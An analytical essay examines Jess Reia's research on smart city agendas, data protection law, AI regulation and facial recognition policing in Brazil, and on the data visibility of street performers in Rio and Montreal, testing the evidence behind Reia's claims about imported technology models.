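# Jess Reia on Data and AI Governance in Brazil and the Global South

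## Reia's claim and why Brazil is the test case

Jess Reia is a policy scholar at the University of Virginia who studies how cities and governments take up digital technology. Companies and institutions in richer countries promote technologies, laws and ideas about good government to the rest of the world. In work on Brazil, Reia argues that these serve unequal societies badly when officials adopt them without local debate or the people, money and rules to manage them. Much of the evidence comes from Brazilian cities, and Reia published much of it with Luã Cruz, a researcher at the State University of Campinas.

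Reia studied in Brazil, earning a first degree in public policy from the University of São Paulo and a master's and doctorate in communication studies from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. From 2011 to 2019 they worked at the Center for Technology and Society of FGV Law School in Rio, which aimed to influence technology law as well as study it. According to the UVA School of Data Science, they then spent two years at McGill University in Montreal, working on open data and on how cities are governed at night. They are now an assistant professor of data science and public policy at UVA, where they help lead the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab. They are also a 2025–2027 Andrew Carnegie Fellow and a research associate at the institute Data & Society.

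"Global South" is a loose name for poorer, mostly formerly colonized countries, and "Global North" for richer and more powerful ones. The division does not follow the equator. Data governance means the rules, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data. The smart city agenda is companies' and governments' push to run cities with sensors, large data sets and automated systems. Reia and Cruz prefer the word "agenda" because there is no agreed definition of a smart city. They also stress that the idea began commercially. IBM registered "smarter cities" as a trademark in 2011, and city governments and universities later adopted the vocabulary.

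In *Seeing through the Smart City Narrative*, Reia and Cruz (2021) explain their focus on Brazil by pointing to its leadership in digital policy and in the movement for residents' right to shape their cities, the size of its market, and old inequalities that technology can deepen. Brazil is also a test case because it had experts, activists and working institutions for this kind of policy well before the smart city vendors arrived. If borrowed models fit badly even there, ignorance of technology can't be the whole explanation. The same history makes Brazil a poor stand-in for countries that lack it.

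### Brazil's record in digital policy

The Portuguese version of that chapter opens Reia and Belli's *Smart Cities no Brasil* (2021), a volume from a research project at the FGV centre, and it tells the history in some detail. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, brings together representatives of government, business, civil society and universities, an arrangement known in the field as multistakeholder. The federal government adopted Creative Commons licences early, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. It also put major bills online for public comment, including a reform of copyright law and the bills that became the Marco Civil da Internet and the General Data Protection Law, or LGPD. The Marco Civil is a 2014 law that sets out the civil rights of internet users. Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, and it came partly into force in 2020.

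Reia and Cruz date the decline to 2016, when Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff. Under Michel Temer, and far more under Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in January 2019, civil society groups lost their channels to the federal government and spent their time defending rights they had already won. On his first day, Bolsonaro abolished the Ministry of Cities, which had given municipalities guidance and money. He also tried to abolish federal councils on which civil society had seats. In October 2019, he issued two decrees on sharing personal data between federal agencies, one of which created a central citizen register that could hold fingerprints and gait data. He consulted no one outside government, and the intelligence agency and the army command later asked for access. Reia and Cruz (2025), in *Smart-Washing the City*, add that the government cited data protection to refuse freedom-of-information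 requests.

Both authors have spent years in public hearings and campaigns on these questions, as they acknowledge, and they write about losing access they once had. The decrees and abolitions are public record, though, and don't depend on anyone's sympathies. The starting date of 2016 is less certain. Temer signed the LGPD in August 2018, two years after the supposed turn, at the end of a long and open process. This looks more like a gradual decline that began in 2016, while some of the older participatory processes continued.

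### Concepts, laws and products

Reia and Cruz do not separate their complaints about imported models, but the complaints are of different kinds and need different evidence.

An idea can arrive with local concerns already left out of it. In 2016 the United Nations conference on housing and urban development in Quito produced the New Urban Agenda, a guide to urban development for the following twenty years. Its item 66 commits governments to adopting the smart city approach. One of the preparatory documents, issue paper 21 on smart cities, presented them as a viable option for the future. Reia and Cruz note in their chapter that the paper never mentions privacy, data governance or data protection. Critics, including Reia, objected that item 66 turned a corporate narrative into official policy.

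The omission is striking, but geography does not explain it well. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same year as the New Urban Agenda, so the South was not alone in worrying about privacy. The paper left out what a seller of urban technology would leave out. Cities can also adapt a concept that they import. Campinas, a city in São Paulo state, wrote its own smart city plan and opened it to comment by e-mail for nearly two months in early 2019. The plan covers privacy, data protection and cybersecurity and favours open-source software. A consultant-led plan in another Brazilian city, discussed in the next section, contains nothing on data protection.

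The complaint about laws is that they can demand more than a town hall can do. The LGPD requires public bodies to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, keep it secure and explain to residents what they are doing. The national regulator can ask them to publish risk assessments. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, some with fewer than 900 inhabitants, and most can't manage without state or federal support. Reia and Cruz report that thousands had not taken even the first steps towards compliance. They also report that hackers attacked more than 300 in three years, through data breaches, ransomware (which locks files until the victim pays) and floods of traffic that knock a service offline. Their legal analysis found "smart" projects that were plainly illegal because the city had skipped a required risk assessment or failed to disclose breaches.

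The compliance figure comes from a 2021 source, although the 2025 article that cites it speaks of "years" since the law took effect. The source can cover at most about the first fifteen months, and regulators could not impose fines until August 2021, so the figure shows only a slow start. The most important unknown is whether the municipalities have caught up since, because a small town that ignored the law when there were no penalties is a different problem from one that still can't comply five years later. The 300 municipalities attacked are a little over 5 percent of the total, but without a comparable rate for towns in Europe or North America, that figure can't be used to judge fit. The attacks do show that some local governments were collecting data they could not protect.

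City governments buy off-the-shelf systems, often through long contracts with private firms, and Reia and Cruz argue that very different cities end up with the same one-size-fits-all products. They use the term "smart-washing" for the wider process of privatizing urban services under the label "smart". Their intuition about products is sound, since a control room designed for a metropolis has little to offer a town of 900 people. But their evidence comes from interviews, legal analysis, and visits to trade fairs and operations centres. These methods are good for finding out how firms sell a system and who takes part in the decisions, but they can't show how the same system performed in two different places.

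A case outside Brazil offers better evidence of that kind. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes how Tanzania's government tried to use AI tools to decide which roads to repair first. The existing algorithms fell short because they had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, while more than 95 percent of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads. The government and a group of researchers then labelled a set of Tanzanian road data by hand and trained a new algorithm from scratch. Anyone can check why the existing algorithms failed and how the problem was fixed, which took local data and people able to build with it.

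### How much does foreign origin explain?

The LGPD is the best place to test the argument, because it is the import people mention most often. Reia and Cruz write that two events pushed the bill through in 2018, the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and Europe's GDPR taking effect. But they also describe the law as the product of a long domestic debate, which lasted more than a decade according to the 2021 chapter and almost a decade according to the 2025 article. In another chapter of the same book, Luca Belli and Danilo Doneda cite an earlier local precedent, a 1986 Rio de Janeiro law that gave residents the right to see the personal data the city held on them and to have it corrected. Two years later, the new national constitution included a similar right, called habeas data.

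The LGPD had plenty of local debate behind it. The problems came afterwards, in enforcement. Vetoes by Temer and Bolsonaro weakened the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), which was meant to enforce the law, and for its first two years it answered to the Presidency. Bolsonaro gave three of the five seats on its board to military officers, who also received the longest terms. Only China and Russia were known to have done anything similar, according to a survey cited in Reia and Cruz's chapter. The authority's advisory council, which was supposed to represent business and civil society, still had no members in May 2021.

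Reliance on a foreign model does not fully explain the problems with Brazil's law. The GDPR requires supervisory authorities to be fully independent, so on this point the LGPD went wrong by departing from the European text. Reia's claim still holds in a narrower form, with two conditions, debate and capacity. The LGPD met the first through a decade of consultation but not the second, because small municipalities still lacked lawyers and security staff.

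Belli and Doneda go further in the other direction and recommend European practice to Brazilian cities, though they say a trial in Brazil would show how far the model depends on regulation and infrastructure. One of their examples is MesInfos, a pilot in Lyon that gave each of 2,700 users personal online storage for the data that companies and public services held on them, so that they could control and use it themselves. The other is Barcelona, which ran a conventional smart city programme of 83 projects from 2011 to 2015 and signed a partnership with the American network firm Cisco in 2012. Under Ada Colau, mayor from 2015, the city changed course. It built Decidim, a platform where residents could make proposals and take part in decisions, opened up its purchasing to smaller suppliers, and made free software the rule in municipal systems. Belli and Doneda also call for more research on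 how such policies affect a city's economy and society, so their case is based more on design and principles than on measured results.

Reia objects to adoption without scrutiny, and one can study Barcelona closely without buying a package from it, so the chapter in Reia's own edited volume does not really contradict Reia. But Barcelona's history complicates any version of the argument based on geography, because a rich European city first bought into the corporate programme and then had to correct it. Ideas also travel from south to north. In 2013 Rio agreed to exchange traffic data with the navigation app Waze, and the company turned that agreement into a template. By August 2018 Waze had 600 partners in 50 countries, and early on most of its partners in the Americas were in North America.

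A broader objection is that the division between North and South is too coarse to support the argument. Png (2022) explains this difficulty in *At the Tensions of South and North* but continues to use the terms. Countries in the South have different political systems and interests, and their views of AI range from hopes of leaping ahead to fears of a new colonialism. There are also poor and subordinated groups inside rich countries and powerful groups inside poor ones. China fits neither category because it has its own history of Western invasion but is also a major exporter of technology and standards. Anthony and colleagues add that many of the dangers they identify for Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia also affect marginalized people in Europe and North America. They cite a commercial algorithm in American health care whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients selected for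 extra care by more than half. They therefore prefer the term "Global Majority" for people and keep North and South for states and institutions.

Brazil illustrates the objection. The main fieldwork took place in São Paulo, Rio and Curitiba, in the country's richest regions, and São Paulo's city government surely has more in common with Barcelona's than with that of a town of 900 people. The North/South division does reflect who writes the rules. Europe and North America produced 58 percent of the 214 initiatives on AI ethics and governance that researchers counted in 2020. But a city's staff, budget and bargaining power with suppliers are probably better guides to whether it will fare badly than whether it is in the North or the South.

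### The data authority and the AI bill since 2021

Law 14,460 of October 2022 made the ANPD less dependent by taking it out of the Presidency and making it a separate public body with its own legal standing. In September 2025 the government issued a provisional measure to turn it into a regulatory agency. A constitutional amendment of February 2022 made data protection a fundamental right but reserved lawmaking on the subject to the federal level. Reia and Cruz had warned about this restriction in their chapter while the amendment was still before Congress. Municipalities do much of the everyday handling of residents' data, and they now can't write their own data protection rules to suit it, so federal guidance and support matter more.

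Artificial intelligence is now raising the same questions again. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* reported that in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, was still writing his report. Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. In late August, during the election campaign, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.

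Even so, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Brazil is legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Their survey covers jurisdictions without a leading AI developer of their own, including the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, so rules without much force are evidently not unique to Brazil.

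They also report an argument that the EU's AI rules may influence companies abroad less than the GDPR did. The GDPR spread partly because firms had to rebuild their data systems to comply, and then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI model can stay the same in every market while only the paperwork changes, so a company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the legal minimum. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost companies too much. If the first argument is right, Brazil could copy the European rules word for word and still get less from foreign suppliers than it did with data protection, unless its own regulators could insist on more.

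## Smart-washing and data colonialism in Brazilian cities

Reia and Cruz modelled the term "smart-washing" on greenwashing, in which a company advertises an environmental record it does not have. The privatization they describe covers both urban services and the cables, data centres and control rooms behind them. They compare it to the earlier privatization of telecommunications, in which companies came to run public networks under long contracts, and consider the urban version more opaque.

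The term combines the claim that the label "smart" misleads people with the claim that private companies take over a public service. Either can be true without the other. A city could openly privatize its street lighting and get better lamps, or it could buy a useless "smart" system and run it with its own staff. Reia and Cruz treat the two as going together, so their cases have to show both.

In their account, trade fairs and city rankings persuade mayors that they need smart technology. Firms gain access through unregulated lobbying and the law on public-private partnerships (PPPs), long-term contracts under which a company finances or runs a public service. A consultancy then writes a technology "master plan" for the city, which becomes the basis for ordinances. Under those rules, companies win contracts that can last decades, and they may exploit the data the city produces.

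The evidence comes from fieldwork between 2018 and 2022, initially funded by the Open Society Foundations, an international grant-maker. Reia and Cruz interviewed researchers, officials, company representatives and fair organizers, and visited three fairs and two operations centres. They also filed freedom-of-information requests for documents that governments had not published. They chose cities that had commissioned plans from consultants, invested in a flagship operations centre, won international awards or hosted big fairs. This is a sensible way to study how the process works where it happens, but it can't show how common the process is across Brazil. The study includes no European or North American city, so it also can't show that Brazilian cities fare worse. Nearly all the fieldwork predates generative AI, so the article's remarks about generative AI are a forecast. The authors' activism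 also bears directly on the subject, since Cruz's contact address is at Idec, a consumer-protection institute that has taken surveillance cases to court.

### Fairs, partnerships and lobbying

Smart City Expo Curitiba, which Reia and Cruz attended in 2018 and 2019, is a joint project of the company iCities and the Spanish fair organizer Fira Barcelona. Anyone could visit the stands, but a ticket for the talks and workshops cost about BRL 1,200, more than the monthly minimum wage of BRL 998. Smart City Business America, the oldest of the three fairs, grew from 250 participants in 2012 to 5,000 in 2018, according to its organizers. Companies that sell urban technology, such as Philips and Engie, sponsor Connected Smart Cities, which publishes an annual ranking of Brazil's smartest cities and gives prizes to mayors whose cities do well in it.

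The Curitiba fair had a VIP room reserved for mayors and companies to talk and negotiate. Reia and Cruz (2023), in *Cidades inteligentes no Brasil*, acknowledge that they had no access to those conversations, so they can't tell whether any deals began there. Henrique Frota of Instituto Pólis, an organization that campaigns on the right to the city, told them that nobody ever invites civil society groups to take part, and that his organization had too much other work to attend. Connected Smart Cities did accept papers from outside researchers and was somewhat more open to universities and civil society. The fairs clearly gave companies privileged access to mayors. It is harder to say whether that access changed what cities bought, which would require comparing the purchases of mayors who attended with those of mayors who didn't.

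Speakers at the fairs promoted PPPs as the main legal tool for making cities more efficient. Governments had used such partnerships for decades before the federal PPP law of 2004 first set specific rules for them, so it is odd to treat the law simply as a loophole. Frota's more basic objection is that a partnership has to make a profit, so its financial design also determines which residents it will serve. That plausibly predicts where a company would put public Wi-Fi, for instance, but Reia and Cruz report no figures on who did and did not receive a service under a partnership.

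Lobbying is still unregulated. A bill to regulate it reached the Senate from the Chamber of Deputies in December 2022, according to its official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2914, de 2022* (2022). A Senate committee approved a revised version two years later and sent it to the constitution and justice committee. It was stuck there on 3 December 2026, almost twenty years after the proposal first came before Congress, according to Carvalho's *'É essencial votar lei do lobby', diz candidato à presidência do Senado* (2026). Efraim Filho, the senator in charge of the bill, planned to consult experts before choosing between a leaner and a stricter law, according to Shores's *O que dizem executivos do lobby sobre uma lei* (2026). Another senator, Alessandro Vieira, warned that the lack of a law leaves a grey zone for lawyers and consultants, according to Shores's *Falta de lei do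 lobby causa problemas nos Três Poderes* (2026). In 2023 Vieira had proposed amendments on a register of lobbyists, electronic diaries and hospitality. If rules like these applied to mayors, outsiders could see who had met whom.

Much of what Reia and Cruz describe as lobbying, however, takes place in Congress. Legislators there form groups called parliamentary fronts around a topic, often with support from companies, and set up fronts for smart cities in 2016 and 2022. The master plans are much better evidence of how a consultancy came to write policy for a particular town hall, which the activity in Congress does not explain.

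### Three master plans

Juazeiro do Norte, in the northeastern state of Ceará, passed Brazil's first municipal smart city law in June 2018. SPIn, a São Paulo consultancy, had approached the city with an offer of feasibility studies for a future public-private partnership. City hall accepted, and a plan largely written by SPIn became law without a public consultation. The law covers big data and the Internet of Things at length, but the words "privacy" and "data protection" don't appear in it. Nor does the right to the city, the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should share in shaping and using the place where they live. The law passed two months before the LGPD, so its drafters had no finished statute to follow, but Congress had been debating data protection for years.

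Reia and Cruz described the plan in 2025 as a commitment of BRL 1.2 million, but they had explained in their 2023 article that SPIn would receive the money only if the city used its studies and went on to hold a tender for the PPP. The winning bidder would then have to reimburse the cost before signing. The risk to the city's budget was therefore smaller than the figure suggests. SPIn's incentive is more troubling than the price, because a study that led to no tender would earn it nothing, which gave it a strong reason to conclude that a PPP was a good idea. Nearly five years later, the city had not carried out the planned actions, and the explanations included obstacles at the state audit court, the pandemic and a change of government.

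In Salvador, the capital of Bahia, the Salvador Smart City Consortium won a competitive tender in December 2019 and received BRL 4.5 million to assess the city's technology, identify its needs and design a strategy. The city launched the plan in May 2022 but had not published it when Reia and Cruz submitted their 2023 article. The competitive tender therefore did not ensure that residents could read the plan once it launched, though the delay the article recorded may have been only a few months, since Reia and Cruz last checked their online sources in August 2022.

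Vitória, the capital of Espírito Santo, used a legal exemption to hire the Smart City Business America Institute without a tender. The institute wrote the city's smart city plan, which was published in 2020. The institute, which runs the São Paulo fair of the same name, had Microsoft as its main sponsor at the time of the fieldwork. Its members were mostly companies interested in the smart city market, so in effect an association of potential suppliers wrote the city's plan.

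Reia and Cruz found in a federal database that SPIn, the Salvador consortium and the institute had shareholders in common, and they infer that private agents were working together. The overlap suggests that connected businesses were selling similar plans in three states while one of them ran a fair for mayors. It doesn't show that anyone rigged the Salvador tender. To establish that, we would need to know who else bid and who owned those firms, which Reia and Cruz do not report.

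The three cases are good evidence that private interests wrote public policy, but much weaker evidence that privatization followed. Reia and Cruz write that firms in these projects often see personal data as a source of revenue, but they identify no contract under which a company gained decades of control over a service or made money from residents' data. None of the cases reaches the end of the process they describe. Juazeiro's plan stalled, and the accounts of Salvador and Vitória end with a document.

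The São Paulo metro provides a better example of that last step. ViaQuatro, the private company with the concession for the yellow line, used its position to collect commercially useful data by capturing images of passengers as they looked at advertisements, with no master plan involved. The state court ruled against it after Idec and public defenders took up the case. But by the time of the 2023 article, the same court had also suspended a facial recognition system on three lines belonging to the public metro company, so keeping a service public does not by itself prevent surveillance.

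### Rio's operations centre

Rio de Janeiro's mayor, Eduardo Paes, hired IBM's Brazilian arm directly to build an operations centre, known as COR, as the city prepared for the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. The centre reportedly cost BRL 14 million, about three times what Salvador later paid for a plan, without adjusting for inflation. It combines data from more than 30 municipal departments so that staff can monitor the city in real time and respond quickly to problems. Fira Barcelona gave Rio its World Smart City award in 2013, and other Brazilian cities, including Manaus, built their own centres.

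An American company supplied the system, a Spanish fair organizer gave the city an award, and other cities followed. This is close to Reia's general account of how technology models spread. But IBM evidently could not control what later mayors did with the system it had sold Rio. The mayor elected in 2016 ended many of COR's data projects, and budget cuts and a new focus on public security left COR less able to coordinate the whole city. When Paes returned to office, he spent his first day, 1 January 2021, at the centre. Reia and Cruz do not say who owned the software or controlled the data under the contract, so it is hard to judge how much the city still depended on the company.

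### Is this data colonialism?

Reia and Cruz connect their findings to writing on both data colonialism and digital colonialism, without separating the two. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out the first idea in a 2018 article, *Data colonialism*, and developed it in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019). They mean the term literally. Historical colonialism took land and resources, made the taking seem normal and produced profits that helped make industrial capitalism possible. Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now do something similar with human life by organizing everyday activities so that they continually yield data for profit. Their examples include Amazon and Alibaba, and they name IBM as a supporter of business data collection. They welcome the GDPR as a challenge to the belief that companies may process data as they please, but object that it relies on individual consent,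 which means little when companies can combine data sets and draw new conclusions about people.

This definition does not require a foreign power. Couldry and Mejias hold that the appropriation happens wherever people or things connect to digital infrastructure, so a passenger in London could be subject to it as much as one in São Paulo. *Colonialismo de dados* (2021), the Brazilian book that Reia and Cruz cite, emphasizes geography more. Its editors, Cassino, Souza and Silveira, stress that data flows do not enrich all places equally and that platforms often work alongside rich and powerful states. One chapter draws on the idea of "coloniality", the means by which rich countries continue to dominate former colonies. The editors are more tentative than the book's title suggests, and describe the book as a mixture of certainties, hypotheses and doubts.

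They also treat digital colonialism as a separate concept, which concerns domination through control of technology, especially by companies in a few powerful countries. In an endorsement of Faustino and Lippold's *Colonialismo digital* (2023), the researcher Tarcízio Silva describes digital colonialism as an updated form of imperialist exploitation. A country can have one problem without the other. A Brazilian company that harvested passengers' data would fit Couldry and Mejias's definition of data colonialism even if no foreign company were involved. A city that rented foreign software under strict limits on data use would depend on foreign technology without giving up much data.

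The colonial description fits Brazilian cities in its stronger, geographical sense only if companies extract residents' data, the profits go elsewhere, and outsiders shape the local rules. The ViaQuatro case clearly involved extraction. The master plans show at most an intention to extract data, and COR mainly pooled data that city departments already held. Rio's agreement with Waze was an exchange, though an exchange can still favour the company that learns to reuse the data in fifty countries.

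The evidence on profit points to inequality within Brazil. The consultancies are based in the wealthy Southeast, and two of their three client cities are in the poorer Northeast. Money therefore left Salvador as a fee for advice rather than as income from data, and there is no sign in these cases that it left the country. IBM, however, did profit from Rio by selling the city a system.

The evidence for outside influence over rules is the strongest of the three. A São Paulo firm proposed and largely wrote a plan that became law in Juazeiro, and an institute whose main sponsor was Microsoft wrote Vitória's. Sponsorship alone doesn't show that Microsoft influenced the text. But Vitória published its plan, so a researcher could compare its technical requirements with the products the institute's sponsors sell.

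Brazilian firms wrote the plans and Brazilian officials hired them, so "private capture", meaning that companies steer public decisions to their own benefit, describes this better than foreign rule. A good argument for the colonial reading is that colonial powers have usually relied on local partners. Even after independence, Brazil kept the Portuguese royal family on the throne until 1889. Brazilian consultants could likewise open cities to the foreign suppliers that sponsor the fairs, including Microsoft, Cisco and Huawei. If most of the spending under a master plan went to such suppliers, on terms that the city could not renegotiate, the consultant's nationality would hardly matter. Checking this would require evidence from contracts, but Juazeiro's plan never produced any spending to trace.

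One could instead use Couldry and Mejias's broader definition, which fits the cases and covers Brazilian companies. But it covers companies in London and Barcelona equally well, so it gives no reason to expect that imported technology will serve Brazil worse than Europe, and it doesn't support Reia's claim about North and South. The narrow definition would support that claim, but it goes beyond what the cases show.

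Brazil relies heavily on foreign platforms, but it is not a complete digital colony. It has its own data protection law, courts that have ruled against surveillance systems, and a consumer authority that fined the clothing chain Hering for using facial recognition on customers without their knowledge. In June 2022, more than 50 state and municipal legislators introduced bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Opponents of surveillance also receive foreign money, including Ford Foundation funding for Brazil's main digital rights coalition. Reia and Cruz acknowledge that long-term ties to technology companies and private foundations influence what such groups campaign on.

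### Techno-authoritarianism

Reia's more recent work focuses more on political power. In *Smart infrastructure, techno-authoritarianism, and the threat to democracy in Brazil*, a commentary based on eight years of fieldwork and legal analysis, Reia (2025) argues that the smart city agenda enables techno-authoritarianism. Authorities and companies install digital infrastructure in the name of innovation, often without democratic debate, and this infrastructure is then used to monitor, control and make money from residents. Reia holds both foreign and local technology companies responsible, an account that fits the master plans better than the language of colonialism does.

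Others have used the term mainly for a type of government. *Defending Brazil from techno-authoritarianism* credits the organization Data Privacy Brasil with coining it to describe the federal executive's attacks on digital rights under Bolsonaro. *Beyond digital repression* applies it to spying, surveillance and state hacking under radical-right governments in Israel, Brazil and Hungary. Reia's argument also covers infrastructure that cities acquire through ordinary purchasing and keep after an election. This claim is harder to establish, because a determined government can manage without smart city vendors, as Bolsonaro did when he created his central citizen register by decree.

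Rio offers some support for Reia's argument. Paes built COR to coordinate city services, and when his successor wanted to concentrate on public security, the control room and data connections were already there. But the successor also cut COR back, so voters could still change its direction by electing a different mayor. They would have much less influence over a surveillance system that a company ran under a decades-long contract, because each new mayor would inherit the contract.

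## Inequality, informality and who appears in the data

People under the same surveillance system face different risks. Officials and their software rely on records that describe some residents much better than others.

Informality means work and living arrangements outside formal contracts, permits, registration or official records. Data visibility means whether and how a group appears in the data institutions use to make decisions. For example, a street vendor can be missing from a city's employment figures but appear many times in its records of fines.

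Much official data is a by-product of paperwork. A city can count its bars because they need licences, and its food carts if their owners register them. Someone who plays the guitar on a corner for an hour leaves no such record.

In the introduction to their 2021 volume, Reia and Belli argue that such gaps can worsen inequality. Data on marginalized people are scarcer and of lower quality, and cities adopt systems that run on these incomplete data. When the systems help decide whom to police or who gets housing and health care, the gaps can lead to discrimination that most harms people who were already worse off. They worry especially about facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crime. They also concede that race and gender need deeper study than their book gives them.

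### Street musicians in Rio and Montreal

The best evidence that official data miss people comes from research on buskers. *Urban Music Governance* (Reia, 2025), an open-access book, compares street performance in Rio de Janeiro and Montreal, mainly through fieldwork between 2013 and 2018. Reia found no official figures on how many performers either city has or how they live. Much of the surviving history comes from police files, laws and letters of complaint, so people who wanted the musicians gone wrote a good part of it. Buskers are also hard to define, because a musician can play legally one hour and illegally the next, and performers disagree about whether someone who only rehearses outdoors is a busker.

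The book has little to do with AI, though in a few passages Reia warns that facial recognition and similar systems could harm people whose work the authorities already treat as an offence. Reia does not test any such system or describe a case in which a camera misidentified a busker. The book therefore supports the claim about missing data but provides very little evidence about automated decisions.

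In Montreal, only the central borough, Ville-Marie, issues permits for busking. From 2008 to 2018, musicians who did not belong to a professional association first had to audition before a committee and score at least 70 out of 100. In 2017, a newcomer paid CAD 205 for a file and a permit, and fines ranged from CAD 100 to CAD 1,000.

The borough of Ville-Marie published no figures on its permits for musicians, and Reia got the 2015 numbers on a post-it note during an interview. The borough issued 134 annual permits that year and 164 the next. These figures include only musicians who could pay. Caroline, an immigrant and single mother, couldn't afford her permit in a bad year and let it lapse, so she was no longer counted even though she still worked as a musician.

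Holding a permit had its own risk. An inspector once stopped a band in which only one musician, Lucas, had a permit. The others refused to identify themselves, so Lucas got the ticket for playing with people who had no permit.

Rio's performers faced more violence. From 2009, a municipal campaign called "Shock of Order" targeted street vendors, homeless people and performers. In the metro, private security was the problem. In August 2015, a guard at Botafogo station punched a flautist, Carlos Adriano Oliveira, in the face and dragged him by the feet. MetrôRio, the company that runs the metro, said it had fired the guard.

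MetrôRio had already tried to bring musicians into an official programme, Estação da Música, in September 2014. They had to audition, play only their own songs or songs out of copyright, and sign over the rights to their image and voice. The company would not pay them, and it forbade them to pass the hat or sell CDs because, it said, it could not encourage passengers to give money or allow untaxed sales. Those terms might suit a musician with a salary who wants publicity, but buskers live on what people put in the hat, and for them the programme meant an hour of unpaid work.

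MetrôRio cancelled the programme and started another, Palco Carioca, in 2016. By 2022 it had grown from three stations to twelve, but it still banned CD sales and required a Brazilian taxpayer number. That requirement shut out undocumented migrants and musicians travelling through from other countries. Wagner José, who tried the programme, told Reia he had never seen the people who play inside the trains performing at the official spots.

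### When performers wrote the law and did the counting

Rio's performers had more success above ground. They worked with a city councillor, Reimont, on a law that would stop the police from moving them on. The city first offered a decree, which they turned down because the next mayor could cancel it. Mayor Eduardo Paes then vetoed their bill. According to Reimont, Paes agreed to discuss it with the artists, expecting ten or fifteen of them, but found more than 300 waiting and gave way.

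Law 5.429 of June 2012 lets people perform in open public spaces without prior authorization. They may accept donations but must finish by 10 p.m. and leave room for pedestrians and traffic. Years later, performers still carried a copy of the law to show the police. In 2015 a councillor proposed banning performances in squares with homes around them, which would have ruled out almost the whole city. Artists packed the chamber to oppose the bill, and the council shelved it in 2017. The 2012 law did not help street vendors, who had suffered under the same campaign.

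In 2014 a street theatre group called Tá na Rua led an informal census of Rio's performers, reasoning that a government that trusts numbers would have to notice them. The census report listed 160 individuals and 600 groups, and the organizers later claimed to have mapped more than 4,000 artists. They published no method and, as Reia points out, had no set criteria for who counted as a busker. Performers outside the group's circle may well be missing from the count.

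The law was already two years old when the census took place, during a festival run by Tá na Rua and three other groups. The city had agreed in 2013 to put about BRL 1.08 million into that festival. Both gains came before the census, so it can't have caused them. The city funded two more editions, the last of them smaller, but never created the department for street performance that the organizers wanted. Reia rightly presents data collection and lawmaking as parts of one effort, but there is much stronger evidence that organizing helped the performers than that the census did.

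### Facial recognition in Brazilian policing

Police facial recognition compares faces on camera with a database, usually of wanted people. In *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), the security research centre CESeC and the federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) counted 337 active projects in Brazil, which could cover 81 million people, or roughly two in five Brazilians. Their researchers said Brazil still had no law governing these cameras and no proper outside control, O Jacaré reported in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025).

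CESeC has also collected 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which it says the technology failed. The best known, according to The Brasilians, involves João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer. Military police took him out of the stands during a football final in Aracaju in April 2024.

CESeC's national count of 24 is almost certainly far too low. São Paulo alone has run a 40,000-camera system called Smart Sampa since 2024, and it has led to mistaken arrests, as AFP reported in *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026). The Taipei Times version (2026) also gives the case for the system, citing 3,000 fugitives captured and nearly 4,000 people caught committing a crime. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), adds that the authorities released more than 8 percent of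 those detained because of identification errors. If that share applies to the 3,000 fugitives, at least 240 people were misidentified in one city, ten times CESeC's national count. This is only a rough guide, because the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated and the summary does not say what went wrong in each case.

Better figures are scarce because the police rarely release them. Researchers who ranked 50 projects for transparency found that 80 percent of the agencies gave no number of arrests and most gave no information on errors, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition*. Bahia reported 1,750 arrests in six years, more than half of them for minor matters such as theft or unpaid child support. So even correct matches often lead to arrests for offences that have little to do with the violent crime that cities cite when they buy these systems.

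The figures on race are older. CESeC traced 184 arrests made with facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90 percent were of Black people, as Rápido no Ar reported in *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. Brazilian statistics usually count people who identify as either black or brown as Black, a group that makes up a little over half the population. The gap is very large, but arrest counts don't measure how often the software was wrong. To show that it misidentifies Black people more often, researchers would need error rates by race. The disparity could also come from where the police put cameras or whose names are on the warrants, in which case even a perfectly accurate system would reproduce it.

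This is a problem for the argument as Reia and Belli state it. Scarce data describes the busker's situation well, but the police have plenty of records on young Black men. The same person can be missing from the data a culture department uses to set its budget and appear too often in a police database. Collecting more data about that person might help with the first problem but do nothing for the second, or make it worse.

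### Being counted safely

Reia accepts that a city is unlikely to spend money on people it doesn't know about. But attempts to count informal workers, such as street vendors, can also lead to more surveillance and tighter laws. Reia argues that visibility is not always desirable, safe or even possible, and that anyone who collects data on marginalized people must also respect their rights. As a starting point, Reia suggests combining official numbers with data that communities gather themselves, and using technology that does no harm. These principles are sound, but they aren't specific enough for an official to decide what to record and what to leave out.

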